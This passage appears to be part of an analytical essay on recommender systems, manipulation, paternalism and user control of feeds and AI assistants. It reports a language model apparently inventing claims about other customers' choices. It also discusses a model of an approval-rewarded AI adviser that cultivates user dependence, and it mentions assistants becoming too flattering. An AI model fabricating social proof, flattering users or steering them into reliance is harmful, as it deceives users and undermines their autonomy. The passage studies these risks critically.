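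Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, wrote a two-sentence explanation of each recommendation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, which differed in how the explanations presented the two greener items.

| What the explanation added | Chose a greener item | Difficulty of choosing (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about sustainability | 51% | 3.60 |
| The bare fact, such as a hotel's certificate | 54% | 3.39 |
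| A benefit, such as less landfill waste | 69% | 2.76 |
| Other customers' choices | 67% | 3.20 |

Describing a benefit or other customers' choices significantly changed what people chose and made choosing feel easier, while stating the bare fact made no significant difference to their choices. Satisfaction with the choice was about the same in all four groups, and the results were similar for coffee and hotels. In the three groups that saw sustainability information, the greener items also carried a badge, because text alone had worked much less well in a pilot study. Participants made one hypothetical choice each, so the effect could be smaller when people spend their own money or see such messages every day.

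This steering is not paternalistic by Dworkin's definition because it aims to benefit the environment instead of the person choosing. The same was true of Milli and colleagues' penalty on hostile tweets when its aim was better public debate. Whether the options are equally good is a separate question, which would matter if the aim were the user's own growth. Suppose a podcast app finds two episodes that suit a listener equally well and promotes the more demanding one. A listener with no settled preference, like Joe in the cafeteria, loses nothing and may be glad not to have to decide.

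That defence is sound, but it covers few real cases. The coffees and hotels were equal only on the features the researchers had asked about. Real hotels differ in price, noise and breakfast, and a certified one that costs €30 more a night is not an equally good choice for everyone. The researchers also left packaging and certificates off the list of features to rank. With those on the list, people who cared about sustainability could have asked for it, and the recommender could have served them without trying to persuade everyone else.

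### Hidden influence

Manipulation can benefit anyone, so steering that isn't paternalistic may still be manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on a person's decisions that works by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily notice it by trying. Persuasion offers reasons that people can weigh, and coercion leaves them only one reasonable option, but both are usually open. Deception is one form of manipulation. On this account, a nutrition label is not manipulative because it helps people think, but putting fruit at eye level plausibly is, because it relies on a bias that diners don't notice.

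The bedtime reminders were not manipulative in this sense, because a celebrity telling viewers to go to bed is open about the aim. The later changes to the feed were hidden, but there is no sign that anyone intended them.

The sustainability explanations are a harder case. Participants could read every word, and most noticed the sustainability content. But the researchers deliberately did not mention sustainability beforehand, and the explanations did not disclose that their wording was meant to change people's choices. The two techniques that worked used framing and the tendency to follow the crowd, which Susser and colleagues give as examples of biases that manipulators exploit.

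The explanations about other customers may also have been deceptive. One, for a coffee, included the words "Customers browsing similar full-bodied blends have also widely chosen this product". The researchers asked the model to describe what similar customers "actually did", but gave it only the user's preferences and the item's attributes, so the model seems to have made the customers up. Halimeh and colleagues found that 99% of the claims about sustainability matched the items' data, but they report no such check on the claims about customers.

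### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger wrote *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* partly to address systems that learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. They analyse manipulation along four dimensions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The penalised recommender was built to counter incentive. A system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, whether or not it has a mind. Covertness is how far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change them.

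| | Bedtime reminders | Sustainability explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The recommender ranked videos by predicted viewing, likes and shares, so it gained by serving whatever kept people watching | The study did not reward the model for greener choices |
| Intent | Doubtful, since updating an estimate of someone's taste need not involve planning | The researchers intended to steer, and the model followed their prompt |
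| Covertness | Low for the reminders, high for the later changes to the feed | The text was visible but its purpose was not |
| Harm | Possibly lost sleep, which nobody measured | Probably slight, apart from false beliefs about other customers |

Under Susser and colleagues' definition, the explanations are more at fault, because people designed them to exploit known biases. The four dimensions also show that the campaign was flawed, because a system rewarded for engagement was learning from an attempt to reduce engagement.

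Each dimension is hard to apply. Judging harm requires a view of how the person would otherwise have fared, and a system could manipulate someone by chance, without any incentive. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary, because someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it has been persuaded rather than manipulated. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) also calls covertness a good proxy for manipulation, but warns that relying on it can backfire.

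*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, objects that they equate manipulation with a loss of autonomy. It argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether autonomy has suffered. Neither experiment tested this. A participant who picked a coffee because the explanation falsely said it was popular may be as able to govern themselves as before, even though they were still treated badly.

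### Why a good aim does not settle the matter

Susser and colleagues accept that a large enough benefit can justify manipulation. A good aim can therefore help to excuse steering people this way, but the steering is still manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation* similarly notes that changing the default on organ-donor forms greatly increases registrations but may still bypass people's deliberation. Steering for a good cause also carries a practical risk, because a prompt that makes a certified hotel more appealing could do the same for the hotel that pays the highest commission. Halimeh and colleagues themselves warn that such methods could covertly steer people against their interests.

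The people who chose the sleep campaign's aim did not control what the recommender learned from the campaign. The aim was also only partly benevolent, since the platform wanted a better public image and a chance to study its ranking system. Luo and colleagues suggest that companies could use campaigns like this to discover tastes their recommenders have missed, though they acknowledge that this conflicts with the goal of well-being. If a platform ran another such campaign to increase viewing but presented it as help with sleep, it would be influencing people intentionally and covertly, even if the clips were exactly the same.

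### Disclosure, consent and reasons

One safeguard, the publicity test, is to check whether an influence would still work if people knew about it and its purpose. Halimeh and colleagues cite earlier research in which nudges often kept their effect after disclosure, but they did not test this with their own explanations. A description of a real environmental benefit might well pass, but the claim about other customers would probably stop working if people knew that a language model had written it without any sales figures.

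Passing the test is not enough. The platform could have told users that it would learn from their reactions to the reminders, and the feed might still have kept them up. Disclosure also can't cover effects the designers haven't foreseen. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) studies a more active kind of disclosure, an interface that alerts people to manipulative tactics during a conversation with a language model. Such alerts could help people notice an influence in time to resist it, unlike a sentence in the terms of service.

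Users have more say when a recommender asks them to consent to the goal it steers them towards. *Characterizing Manipulation* gives the example of a student who asks a recommender for help learning mathematics. A system that orders exercises would be useless if it had no effect on what the student believes, so a rule against all deliberate influence would forbid the help the student asked for. The paper also suggests asking people how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and later asking whether they approve of any change. It recognises that the platform may have a financial interest in ignoring their answers.

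Consent to a goal does not cover every means of reaching it. Someone who wants to sleep earlier has agreed to reminders, perhaps even annoying ones, but not to a feed that improves with each reminder they watch. Similarly, wanting to buy greener coffee does not imply consent to being shown false claims about other customers.

Explanations could instead give people reasons and let them decide. But in the experiment, simply stating that a hotel had a Green Key certificate changed almost nothing. Participants may have understood what the certificate was and not cared, in which case the more persuasive wording bypassed their indifference. Or the name may have meant nothing to them, in which case explaining its benefits told them something useful. Testing a sentence about what a hotel must do to earn the certificate would help distinguish these possibilities. The model's wording, about "helping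 preserve the planet for generations to come", is closer to advertising.

### Abstaining, and measuring what happens afterwards

A recommender can also decline to recommend anything. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, take the example of someone who crosses town in heavy traffic to a highly rated restaurant and wishes they had gone to a café nearby. They define the net benefit of an outing as its value to the user minus the cost of getting there, and propose two rules:

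- Recommend an outing only if the probability that its net benefit is at least zero exceeds some threshold.
- Recommend it only if the expected regret, meaning how much better the best available option would have been, is below some tolerance.

If nothing passes, the system stays silent or suggests something safer, such as a place closer to home.

Suppose the restaurant is worth 6 to the user, minus 5 for the journey, while the café is worth 4, minus 1 for the journey. The expected net benefit is 1 for the restaurant and 3 for the café. Because both figures are uncertain, the restaurant might have a 65% chance of being worth the trip. It would then pass the first rule with a threshold of 50% but not 80%. It would fail the second rule with a tolerance of 1, because the expected regret is at least 2.

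Uğurel and Yabe developed the rules for simulated travellers, whose true preferences are known. A real recommender would have to estimate them, which raises the difficulties Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The rules also suit restaurant recommendations better than personal growth. A newcomer to opera may well regret the first three evenings, so a cautious system would never suggest opera, even to someone determined to learn to love it. It is also unclear how a video feed should abstain. It could stop playing at 2 a.m., which a viewer might welcome if they had asked for it, but doing so unasked would be hard paternalism.

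The sleep campaign is a strong reason to keep measuring after an intervention ends. If the platform had counted only how many people received a reminder, the campaign would have looked successful. Its effect on viewing was visible within a week, but finding out how long the effect lasted took two more months of data. Time on the app is also the wrong final measure for a campaign about sleep, and a survey of how well people slept would have been more useful. A platform could also try keeping reactions to such campaigns out of the data that trains its recommender.

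### An adviser whose influence grows

Follow-up is especially important when influence builds up through many harmless-looking steps. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI adviser that can only send messages, which the user is always free to ignore. Someone asks it for driving directions, finds them reliable and stops checking them. A year later, they can't work out the route on their own.

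In the model, ε is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message it becomes

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where δ is how quickly reliance fades and η is how strongly the message builds it. In each round, the adviser can simply answer as helpfully as possible, which adds nothing to reliance, or it can cultivate reliance with a message that is more engaging but slightly less useful. Cultivating lowers the user's approval now, but people who rely on the adviser second-guess it less and approve of it more later. An adviser rewarded for approval therefore gains from cultivation if the relationship lasts long enough.

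Oberman works through a case in which a cultivating message lowers approval by 0.1 units and initially raises ε by 0.01, reliance doesn't fade, and each round counts for 5% less than the one before. Sending a cultivating message at the start is worthwhile only if the session lasts at least 16 rounds, because the message gains back about 0.102 units over 16 rounds but only about 0.097 over 15. With no limit on the number of rounds, the adviser's best strategy is to cultivate for 64 rounds, until the person follows its advice about 47% of the time, and then simply to answer.

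No single message in that sequence has much effect, so checking messages one at a time would not reveal the problem. Checking ε before launch would not help either, because the conversation later changes it. Oberman finds that a cap on ε, enforced from outside the conversation, limits how much control a person can lose. Wiping the adviser's influence at short enough intervals removes its incentive to cultivate. Neither safeguard reverses what has already happened, such as the person quitting a job on the adviser's recommendation. Both also limit useful help.

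This analysis applies even to a kind adviser. Oberman measures a person's power by what they could still secure whatever the adviser said. This follows the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that being subject to someone's arbitrary power makes a person less free even if that power is never used. In the worked example, someone who would always choose a worthwhile task when alone can be sure of doing it only 53% of the time once ε reaches 47%, even if the adviser happens to recommend the task every day.

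The model is a deliberate caricature and uses no data from real users. It leaves out changes in a person's goals and their ability to use advice as a reason in forming their own plan, both of which matter for growth. A driver who hears the recommended turn, infers that there is traffic ahead and picks a different road is relying on the adviser without obeying it. Explanations that give reasons are meant to make such reliance possible.

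## Feeds and assistants that take written instructions

Oberman's adviser gains influence without the user ever saying how much they want it to have. Some newer feeds and assistants let users state what they want to see, or what role the system should play, and work partly or wholly from that statement. Users then supply the standard themselves, but designers' judgement still counts because designers decide how to interpret an instruction, how much weight to give it against later behaviour, and what people get if they never write one.

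### Three ways of taking instructions

MySky is a feed for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. Jonathan Stray, who co-wrote the four-stage account of how platforms build a feed, created MySky with Renée DiResta of Georgetown University. It had over 60,000 daily users by 28 August 2026, according to *GreenEarth is now MySky* (Stray, 2026).

MySky's settings panel lets users adjust most of the pipeline. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) shows a feed set to draw 30% of its posts from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked, and 25% from popular posts. Raising one share lowers the others. MySky then scores each post for predicted engagement and for how constructive it is, and combines the two scores with weights that the user can change.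 The weights are equal by default, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*.

Take the nurse's explanation of a drug trial and the jibe about a politician again, with invented scores between 0 and 1.

| Post | Engagement | Constructiveness | Total at the default | Total with engagement at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Jibe | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The explanation comes first until the user raises the weight on engagement above 60%. A "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel shows how each component affected a post's position. MySky mostly takes settings rather than written instructions. In late September, AT Protocol listed a language model as "coming soon". The model would score posts against a user's description of their ideal feed.

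Bonsai, a research system built at Princeton, already works from a description. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, divide the process into four stages:

1. Planning: a language model turns the description into suggested sources and a list of things to include or limit, all of which the user can edit.
2. Sourcing: the software collects recent posts from those sources and looks for new ones every 30 minutes.
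3. Curating: a language model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the user's list. Posts the user strongly prefers get 8 or more, and posts they never want get 0 and disappear.
4. Ranking: each post earns points for its place in three separate rankings, by relevance, recency and popularity. The user picks a style, such as "Focused" or "Trending", that sets how much each ranking counts.

The user's own clicks play no part in this, though other people's likes, replies and reposts determine popularity.

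Meta's Your Algorithm feature lets Instagram users adjust topics, and on 13 October 2026 the company announced controls for Facebook that use a language model to interpret requests written in people's own words. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, reports that recommendations can change within the same session, but that Meta combines the instructions with its existing signals, such as users' behaviour. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, reports that when the Instagram controls reached the main feed in June, they did not let people ask for more posts from accounts they follow.

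| | MySky | Bonsai | Meta's controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users can set | Sources and ranking weights | A description, then sources, preferences and ranking style | Topics on Instagram, written requests on Facebook |
| Role of their own behaviour | Half the ranking score by default, and some of the sources | None | Combined with their requests |
| What designers still decide | What "constructive" means | How the model interprets the description | How much a request counts |

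### Who decides what is constructive

*Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains that MySky's score rewards signs of reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect. It penalises generalisation, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity. The score builds on classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Anger and strong disagreement can still count as constructive.

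Where constructive anger ends and moral outrage begins is a value judgement, and people will disagree about it. Suppose a tenant writes that her family has had no heating for three weeks and that landlords in her city are all the same. The personal experience raises the post's constructiveness score and the generalisation lowers it, but her neighbours and her landlord may disagree about whether the generalisation is fair. A reader who thinks the score is too hard on such posts can lower the weight on constructiveness, but that also reduces the reward for careful reasoning in other posts. Users can therefore control how much constructiveness counts, but not how it is scored, unless they can program and want to run their own version of the open-source code.

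Tech and Social Cohesion, which supports MySky, concedes that a system cannot decide from the top what good conversation looks like for everyone, since communities divide along different lines. *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms* (Stray, 2026) lists controllable, transparent, informative, trustworthy and constructive among the qualities of a good algorithm. Few people would object to any of these, but they can conflict. When a user wants a less constructive feed, MySky prioritizes control and provides it.

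The score is also meant largely to improve public debate, like Milli and colleagues' penalty on hostile tweets, so the objection to it is less about paternalism than about whose values it reflects. The score grew out of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested alternative rankings on nearly 10,000 users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. One of the more successful rankings reduced people's hostility towards the other political side.

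MySky's default, an even split between engagement and constructiveness, matters even though users can change it with a slider. DiResta and Kramer complain that big platforms have "tremendous power in default settings", and MySky has that power too. In Liang and Willemsen's music study, the influence of a slider's starting position faded within weeks, but participants saw the slider in every session after the first, whereas someone scrolling through MySky may never open the panel. Still, MySky's users chose a feed advertised as constructive, which makes this default fairly easy to defend.

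### What fifteen people did with Bonsai

El Malki and colleagues asked 15 Bluesky users to try Bonsai for a median of 11 days and interviewed each of them before and after. The participants built 36 feeds. Twenty combined two or more topics, and for 15 the participants asked Bonsai to remove or reduce something, such as American politics or "outrage-farming content". Annotators compared posts with the users' instructions and judged 70% of the posts relevant and 16% irrelevant. They thought Bonsai should have excluded another 7%.

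Several participants felt freer because the feed no longer learned from their clicks. One participant could like or repost something without worrying about how it would affect later recommendations. Others said they follow academic colleagues partly out of politeness, and were glad that those colleagues' posts no longer filled their feed. On an ordinary platform, a like both sends a message to a friend and changes what the feed recommends, and people can't easily do one without the other.

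Some participants found instructions hard or uncomfortable to write. One tried to describe their sense of humour and mostly failed. Another wanted to see less of a political conflict that was harming their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people had to live through the conflict. A third admitted to creating an echo chamber on any feed, but disliked having to spell out the rules for one.

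Putting a wish into words makes people consider whether they accept it as their own, which is close to Frankfurt's test and more than a click requires. But people may also leave out wishes that they endorse but are embarrassed to state. The person who avoided asking for less news of the conflict might have been better served by a feed that showed less of it because they scrolled past it. Like the "ideal" ratings in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, written instructions may therefore be biased towards what sounds respectable.

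The effort put some people off. Four participants worked on their feeds and thought the results were worth it, including one who spent an extra five minutes adding accounts for a college sports feed. Five were satisfied early and made few changes. The other six were dissatisfied with their first feed and either gave up or started a different one. One of the six had asked for posts by local people. Bonsai had no data on where anyone lived, but it tried to fill the request and did not make its limits clear. Another participant summed up the general mood: "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control".

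All but one of the participants were academics, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how the public would respond to such a system. Eleven days is also too short to learn whether anyone grew. The study does show that people can get a usable feed by writing a few sentences, and that many will want to do no more than that. El Malki and colleagues worry that large platforms could exploit this by offering "user agency theatre", meaning controls that few people use and that barely change the underlying system.

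### A click during a pause

Trattner, who researches news recommenders, begins with a reader whose friend is being tested for a serious illness. For two weeks the reader watches everything about the illness. The results are reassuring and both friends move on, but the feed keeps showing items about it. The reader can now tell the feed to stop. Trattner asks what should happen if the reader later behaves as though they had never given that instruction.

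Suppose a feed shows a video if its score is at least 5, and disaster videos score 8 for Maya because she watched dozens after an earthquake. On 1 June she asks for a month without them. If the system treats her request as one signal among several, it might subtract 4 points, which lowers the score to 4 and removes the videos from her feed. On 9 June a river floods the town where her sister lives, and Maya searches for a video of the flood and watches it to the end. The system raises its estimate of her interest by 1.5 points, which brings the score to 5.5. Disaster videos return to her feed with three weeks of the pause left, although she never cancelled it and the system did not notify her that it had ended. If she watches any of them, the score rises further.

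Trattner argues that an explicit pause should last for its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it, while the effect of a softer request to "show less" can keep adapting to behaviour. In Maya's case, the system would remove recommended disaster videos until 1 July, whatever their score. She could still find the flood through search or a local newspaper she follows, because Trattner would not apply the pause to either.

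Honouring the pause despite the click seems right, mainly because the click is poor evidence that Maya wants the pause to end. She may have been worried about her sister, given in to a habit she is trying to break, or changed her mind about the pause. If she has changed her mind, she can say so, and keeping the pause until then does her little harm. Ending it on a guess does her more harm, because she then can't rely on the control at all.

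The system could also ask Maya one question a day or two after the flood, or at the end of the month. A message on the evening of the flood would reach her when she is most anxious, and a message after every click would be a nuisance. The platform also has to decide what to do with the evidence it gathers during the pause. If it keeps its raised estimate of 9.5 and lifts the penalty on 1 July, Maya's feed will fill with disaster stories that morning. It could discard what it learned about the topic during the pause, or show her the estimate and let her correct it.

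Even a firm rule leaves room for interpretation. A documentary about Pompeii concerns a disaster, but probably not the kind Maya meant to exclude, and she may still want to hear about flood insurance. Trattner distinguishes the source, the subject and the style of coverage, and wants the interface to show how it has interpreted a request. This would also let people test a platform's promises, for instance by checking whether an excluded topic returns before the exclusion is due to end.

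### Tying oneself to the mast

Maya can cancel her pause whenever she likes. Some people want an instruction they can't cancel, because they expect to ask for the wrong thing later. Philosophers call this precommitment, and the usual example is Ulysses in Homer's *Odyssey*. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. He tells them to ignore any order to release him, and they tighten the ropes when he signals to be let go during the song.

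The crew overrule Ulysses for his own good, but he agreed to it beforehand, so this is not an ordinary case of paternalism. Someone could similarly precommit their feed by blocking short videos after midnight for a month and giving up the power to lift the block. The phone-limit experiment that Brown cites suggests that there is demand for this kind of commitment.

One objection is that the man at the mast is also Ulysses, and he is withdrawing his consent as clearly as he can. To ignore him, the crew must believe that his earlier self has more authority than his present one, and they have good reasons to. He predicted exactly how the song would affect him, the effect will pass within the hour, the alternative is death, and he will thank them afterwards.

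Few instructions to a feed meet all these conditions. If Maya had locked her pause so that it blocked searches too, it would have kept her from finding out about her sister's town, a need she hadn't foreseen when she set it. A person's earlier judgment may also be the worse one. Someone who bans all comedy on a miserable Sunday, after wasting an afternoon, is not obviously wiser then than when they want a laugh on Wednesday.

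Growth raises a further difficulty because values can change permanently. Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever loses his ideals and asks her to. Years later, he does ask. He now sincerely holds different values, unlike Ulysses, who was only temporarily under the influence of the Sirens' song. His wife has to choose between keeping her promise to his younger self and doing what he now wants. Someone who tells a feed at twenty to make them a serious reader of philosophy, but at thirty would rather learn carpentry, is more like the Russian than like Ulysses.

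A waiting period respects both selves reasonably well, and the system doesn't have to determine which one is the true self. If cancelling a block takes effect after twelve hours, someone who craves videos at one in the morning will probably have lost the craving by lunchtime, while someone who has changed their mind will still want the block gone. Longer or irrevocable locks are harder to justify, especially on news, where the user may need something they didn't anticipate. For goals that take years, the user should always be able to cancel.

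It also matters who enforces the limits a user sets. Ulysses's crew gained nothing if he gave in to the song, but a platform that sells advertising earns money when a user gives in to the feed. A user who wants their limits enforced might do better with software from another company.

### Whether people can use the control they have

Control over a feed helps only people who notice it, want it and can tell a good setting from a bad one. For *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021), Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues surveyed 120 Americans who had spent at least three hours on YouTube in the previous week. Each person named three things about the mobile app that made them feel most in control of their time and three that made them feel least in control. The table lists the six features they named most often.

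| Feature | Number of responses | Share naming it as reducing control |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 128 | 77% |
| Adverts | 55 | 98% |
| Playlists | 39 | 0% |
| Search | 36 | 33% |
| Subscriptions | 35 | 0% |
| Autoplay | 32 | 87% |

People felt in control when they had decided something in advance, such as what to put in a playlist. The end of a playlist also gave them a natural place to stop. Recommendations could reduce this sense of control even when they were relevant. Everyone who mentioned irrelevant recommendations said they reduced control, and about half of those who mentioned relevant ones said the same, because good suggestions were hard to resist. One person marked tempting videos "Not interested" if they weren't educational, because the app had no button for videos they wanted to watch but wished they didn't.

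These answers describe how much control people felt they had, which can differ from how much they actually had. People credited their own willpower for being in control in 28 responses, but blamed a lack of willpower for losing control in only one. Lukoff and colleagues suspect a self-serving bias.

The amount of control people want also varies with what they are doing. In separate design sessions with 13 users, participants preferred interfaces with more control when they had a specific purpose, such as cooking from a recipe, and were happy to let the app choose when they wanted to relax. Letting the app choose for an evening can also be an autonomous decision, so a good system would not make people justify every video.

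Recognising a better algorithm is a separate skill. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) tested it with 284 Americans. Schleef first measured how much risk each participant liked. In each round, participants then chose one lottery from a ranked list of ten, with possible prizes of $0, $5 and $10. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by their value to the participant, and the other by that value minus the lottery's cost to an imaginary platform. Participants used each algorithm for ten rounds, labelled "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2", without learning what either was designed to maximise.

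With the platform's algorithm, people chose lotteries worth about $0.70 less on average than with the other algorithm. They seem to have noticed a difference, since they took the top item 21% of the time with the platform's algorithm and 45% of the time with the other. Schleef then gave each person $1, which they could keep or spend on improving their chances of getting a particular algorithm for ten final rounds. Each percentage point above an even chance cost 2 cents. On average, people spent 14 cents to improve their chances of getting the better algorithm, but the amount they spent was almost unrelated to how much it had helped them.

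Schleef concludes that a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers. The result supports this less firmly than it first appears, because the price was too high. Only one of the final rounds could count towards a person's winnings, so spending the whole dollar raised the expected prize by about half of $0.70, or 35 cents. Schleef shows that everybody would have maximised their winnings by paying nothing, so even perfect judges' payments would not have tracked their gains. But these participants did pay, which suggests that they had a rough sense of which list they liked and little idea of what it was worth. Schleef acknowledges that telling them what each algorithm aimed for might have helped. But money is an unusually simple standard, and it would be much harder to tell within twenty rounds whether a feed was improving one's taste in music.

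Figures on how many people change their feed settings are scarce. According to PPC Land's *Bluesky tests new features to improve reply quality and user control*, Bluesky said of its reply controls that "many people don't realize they exist". In the YouTube survey, only one of the 120 participants mentioned deleting videos from their history, which stops the app from basing recommendations on those videos. No survey question covered this directly, so others may have known about it.

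Some people reject the tools outright. Bluesky's own app for building feeds, Attie, takes typed commands, much like a chatbot (*Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*). By 31 March, 142,695 Bluesky users had blocked Attie's account and 2,259 had followed it, according to MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app*. Many of the blocks may have come automatically from shared lists of AI accounts, so the numbers probably reflect dislike of AI more than dislike of control. They still count against the expectation that language models will give everybody control over their feeds.

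### An assistant that may disagree

Chatbots take written instructions, and their usual fault is to be too agreeable in following them. Developers commonly train language models on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works for summaries and code, whose quality people can judge at once, but not for advice about relationships or long-term goals. They give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may well be true, but repeated for weeks, it can keep the person from facing the situation. Rating any single reply would not reveal this.

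One proposal is for every provider to offer at least one mode optimised for long-term wellbeing, which users would switch on themselves. Users would also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them when it matters. To train such a mode, a provider could reward replies that do things psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. It could also train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out. The most direct and most expensive method would be to follow up with consenting users weeks later and favour the kinds of conversation that left them with less regret.

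Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by giving users a choice of assistant, reasons for its advice and the right to override it. Suppose a writer picks the coach, says they want to finish a novel by March, and in January asks for comments on a fifth version of chapter one. Because the writer set the goal, the coach may point out that a fifth version doesn't fit the March deadline and suggest moving on. If the writer still wants comments, the coach has to provide them. The writer can also change the goal or switch to the concierge.

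This is a good but incomplete answer. The coach interferes only with the writer's advance consent, gives a reason the writer can assess, and then defers to the writer, so it is at most paternalistic about means. The paper also praises parents who don't give in to every request for sweets, but this comparison fits the proposal badly because parents don't need a child's consent and can refuse for good. Its comparisons to therapists and mentors fit better, because adults choose them and can leave.

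The right to override is also limited, because the writer can reject a particular piece of advice but not the measure of wellbeing used to train the model. Anderson and colleagues suggest established questionnaires, including one on satisfaction with life. Parfit's Derek, who wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, would count as a failure on that scale if he succeeded. Rewarding a model for how people feel weeks later also has the flaw that Carroll and colleagues found in final reward, since the model could learn to lower people's expectations. The paper proposes tracking several outcomes at once, which reduces these risks, but someone still has to choose the outcomes. Nobody has yet tested whether people would choose the mode or be better off with it.

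Two large developers already describe their aims in terms somewhat like the proposal's. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it judged ChatGPT less by time spent than by whether people left having done what they came for, though it also looked at whether they returned. In its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic asks the model to consider people's long-term wellbeing, avoid fostering reliance they would not endorse on reflection, and respect their right to make their own decisions. Both companies state these aims for the ordinary product, not for a mode that users switch on. They therefore cannot offer the defence that users chose a wellbeing mode, and have to rely more on giving reasons and yielding to the user.

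A company's stated aim for an assistant also doesn't show how the assistant behaves. Anderson and colleagues note that OpenAI had to withdraw updates that made its model too flattering, which suggests how far training can drift from what a company intends. They want providers to disclose what each mode optimises for and to repeat the same wellbeing tests after every major update. Otherwise, an assistant that a user chose as a coach might become a flatterer after an update, even if the user hasn't changed any settings.

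### What opting in leaves to the designer

Anderson and colleagues concede that opting in does not remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface framing can still steer people. How much remains depends on what the user agreed to. Someone who turns up MySky's constructiveness slider has consented to fewer hostile posts, can check the effect on any post, and can move the slider back if they dislike the result. Very little of this is paternalistic, even if the user would have defined "constructiveness" differently.

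A label such as "wellbeing" or "coach" gives designers far more latitude. Someone who asks for a coach has probably agreed to hear that they are putting off their novel, but it is less clear that they have agreed to a model classifying them as too attached to their mother or monitoring their messages for signs of lost sleep. Anderson and colleagues suggest watching for disrupted sleep and growing dependence, which could catch a serious crisis. Users should agree to this monitoring when they choose the mode, after seeing an example or two of what the coach might raise.

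Switching off a coach also differs from moving a slider back, because the coach can question the decision and has a good deal of information about the user. Giving one brief reason to continue would fit the role the user chose. If the coach kept arguing after the user had decided, or made them feel guilty, it would be pressing a view of their good on someone who had withdrawn consent. The control that ends the mode should therefore sit outside the conversation, so that the coach can't interfere with it.

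Trattner points out that better controls can't replace safe defaults for users who don't open the settings, and the evidence from Bonsai and YouTube suggests there will be many of them. Someone has to choose for these users, but they can at least correct that choice if the default is easy to see and change.

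## Laws that set a standard for the user or require a choice

Companies choose most defaults, but governments have begun to restrict how they do it. China requires recommenders to promote state-approved values. Laws and draft laws in the European Union, Australia and Minnesota mostly leave the values to users and require companies to offer them a choice or some form of control. The two approaches overlap, since China also requires companies to let users turn recommendations off, and EU regulators object to some of the effects feeds have on people.

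### China's approved values and its off switch

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation have applied since 1 March 2022. Four government bodies issued them, with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, in overall charge. The rules cover ranked lists and search filters as well as personalised feeds, according to DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).

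Article 6 requires providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and to spread "positive energy", an official term for uplifting content that generally suits the Communist Party. Article 11 requires them to present content with mainstream values in the places people see first, such as front pages, lists of popular searches and pop-up windows. Article 8 forbids algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Article 14 forbids providers from using algorithms to manipulate lists of popular searches or influence public opinion, which stops them from promoting their own views in the way Articles 6 and 11 require them to promote the state's.

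The rules also give users some rights. Under Article 16, providers must tell users that they use algorithmic recommendation and publish its purposes and basic workings. Under Article 17, they must offer either a version that ignores users' personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendation off. They must also let users select or delete the tags that describe them, so someone a shopping app labelled a new parent can remove the label. A Chinese commentary that CSIS translated, *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河* ("Algorithmic recommendation can finally be switched off, and China's rule is a world first"), reports finding and testing such switches on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the shopping app Taobao.

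Users can delete tags such as "football" and switch off personalisation, but they can't opt out of approved values such as "positive energy", because everyone sees the front page and the popular searches. The penalties for companies that don't provide the switch are modest. Authorities start with a warning and an order to fix the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or about US$14,000.

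The ban on addictive algorithms is plausibly paternalistic because it aims to protect users from their own habits. The duty to promote mainstream values is harder to classify. Article 1 lists socialist values, national security and the public interest among the purposes of the rules, and steering people for the benefit of the state isn't paternalism by Dworkin's definition, though it is no better for their autonomy. To the extent that officials think these values are good for the reader, the duty is paternalism about ends. It is also close to what Berlin feared, since an authority decides what people's better selves would read and the reader has no way to correct that decision.

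### An option without profiling

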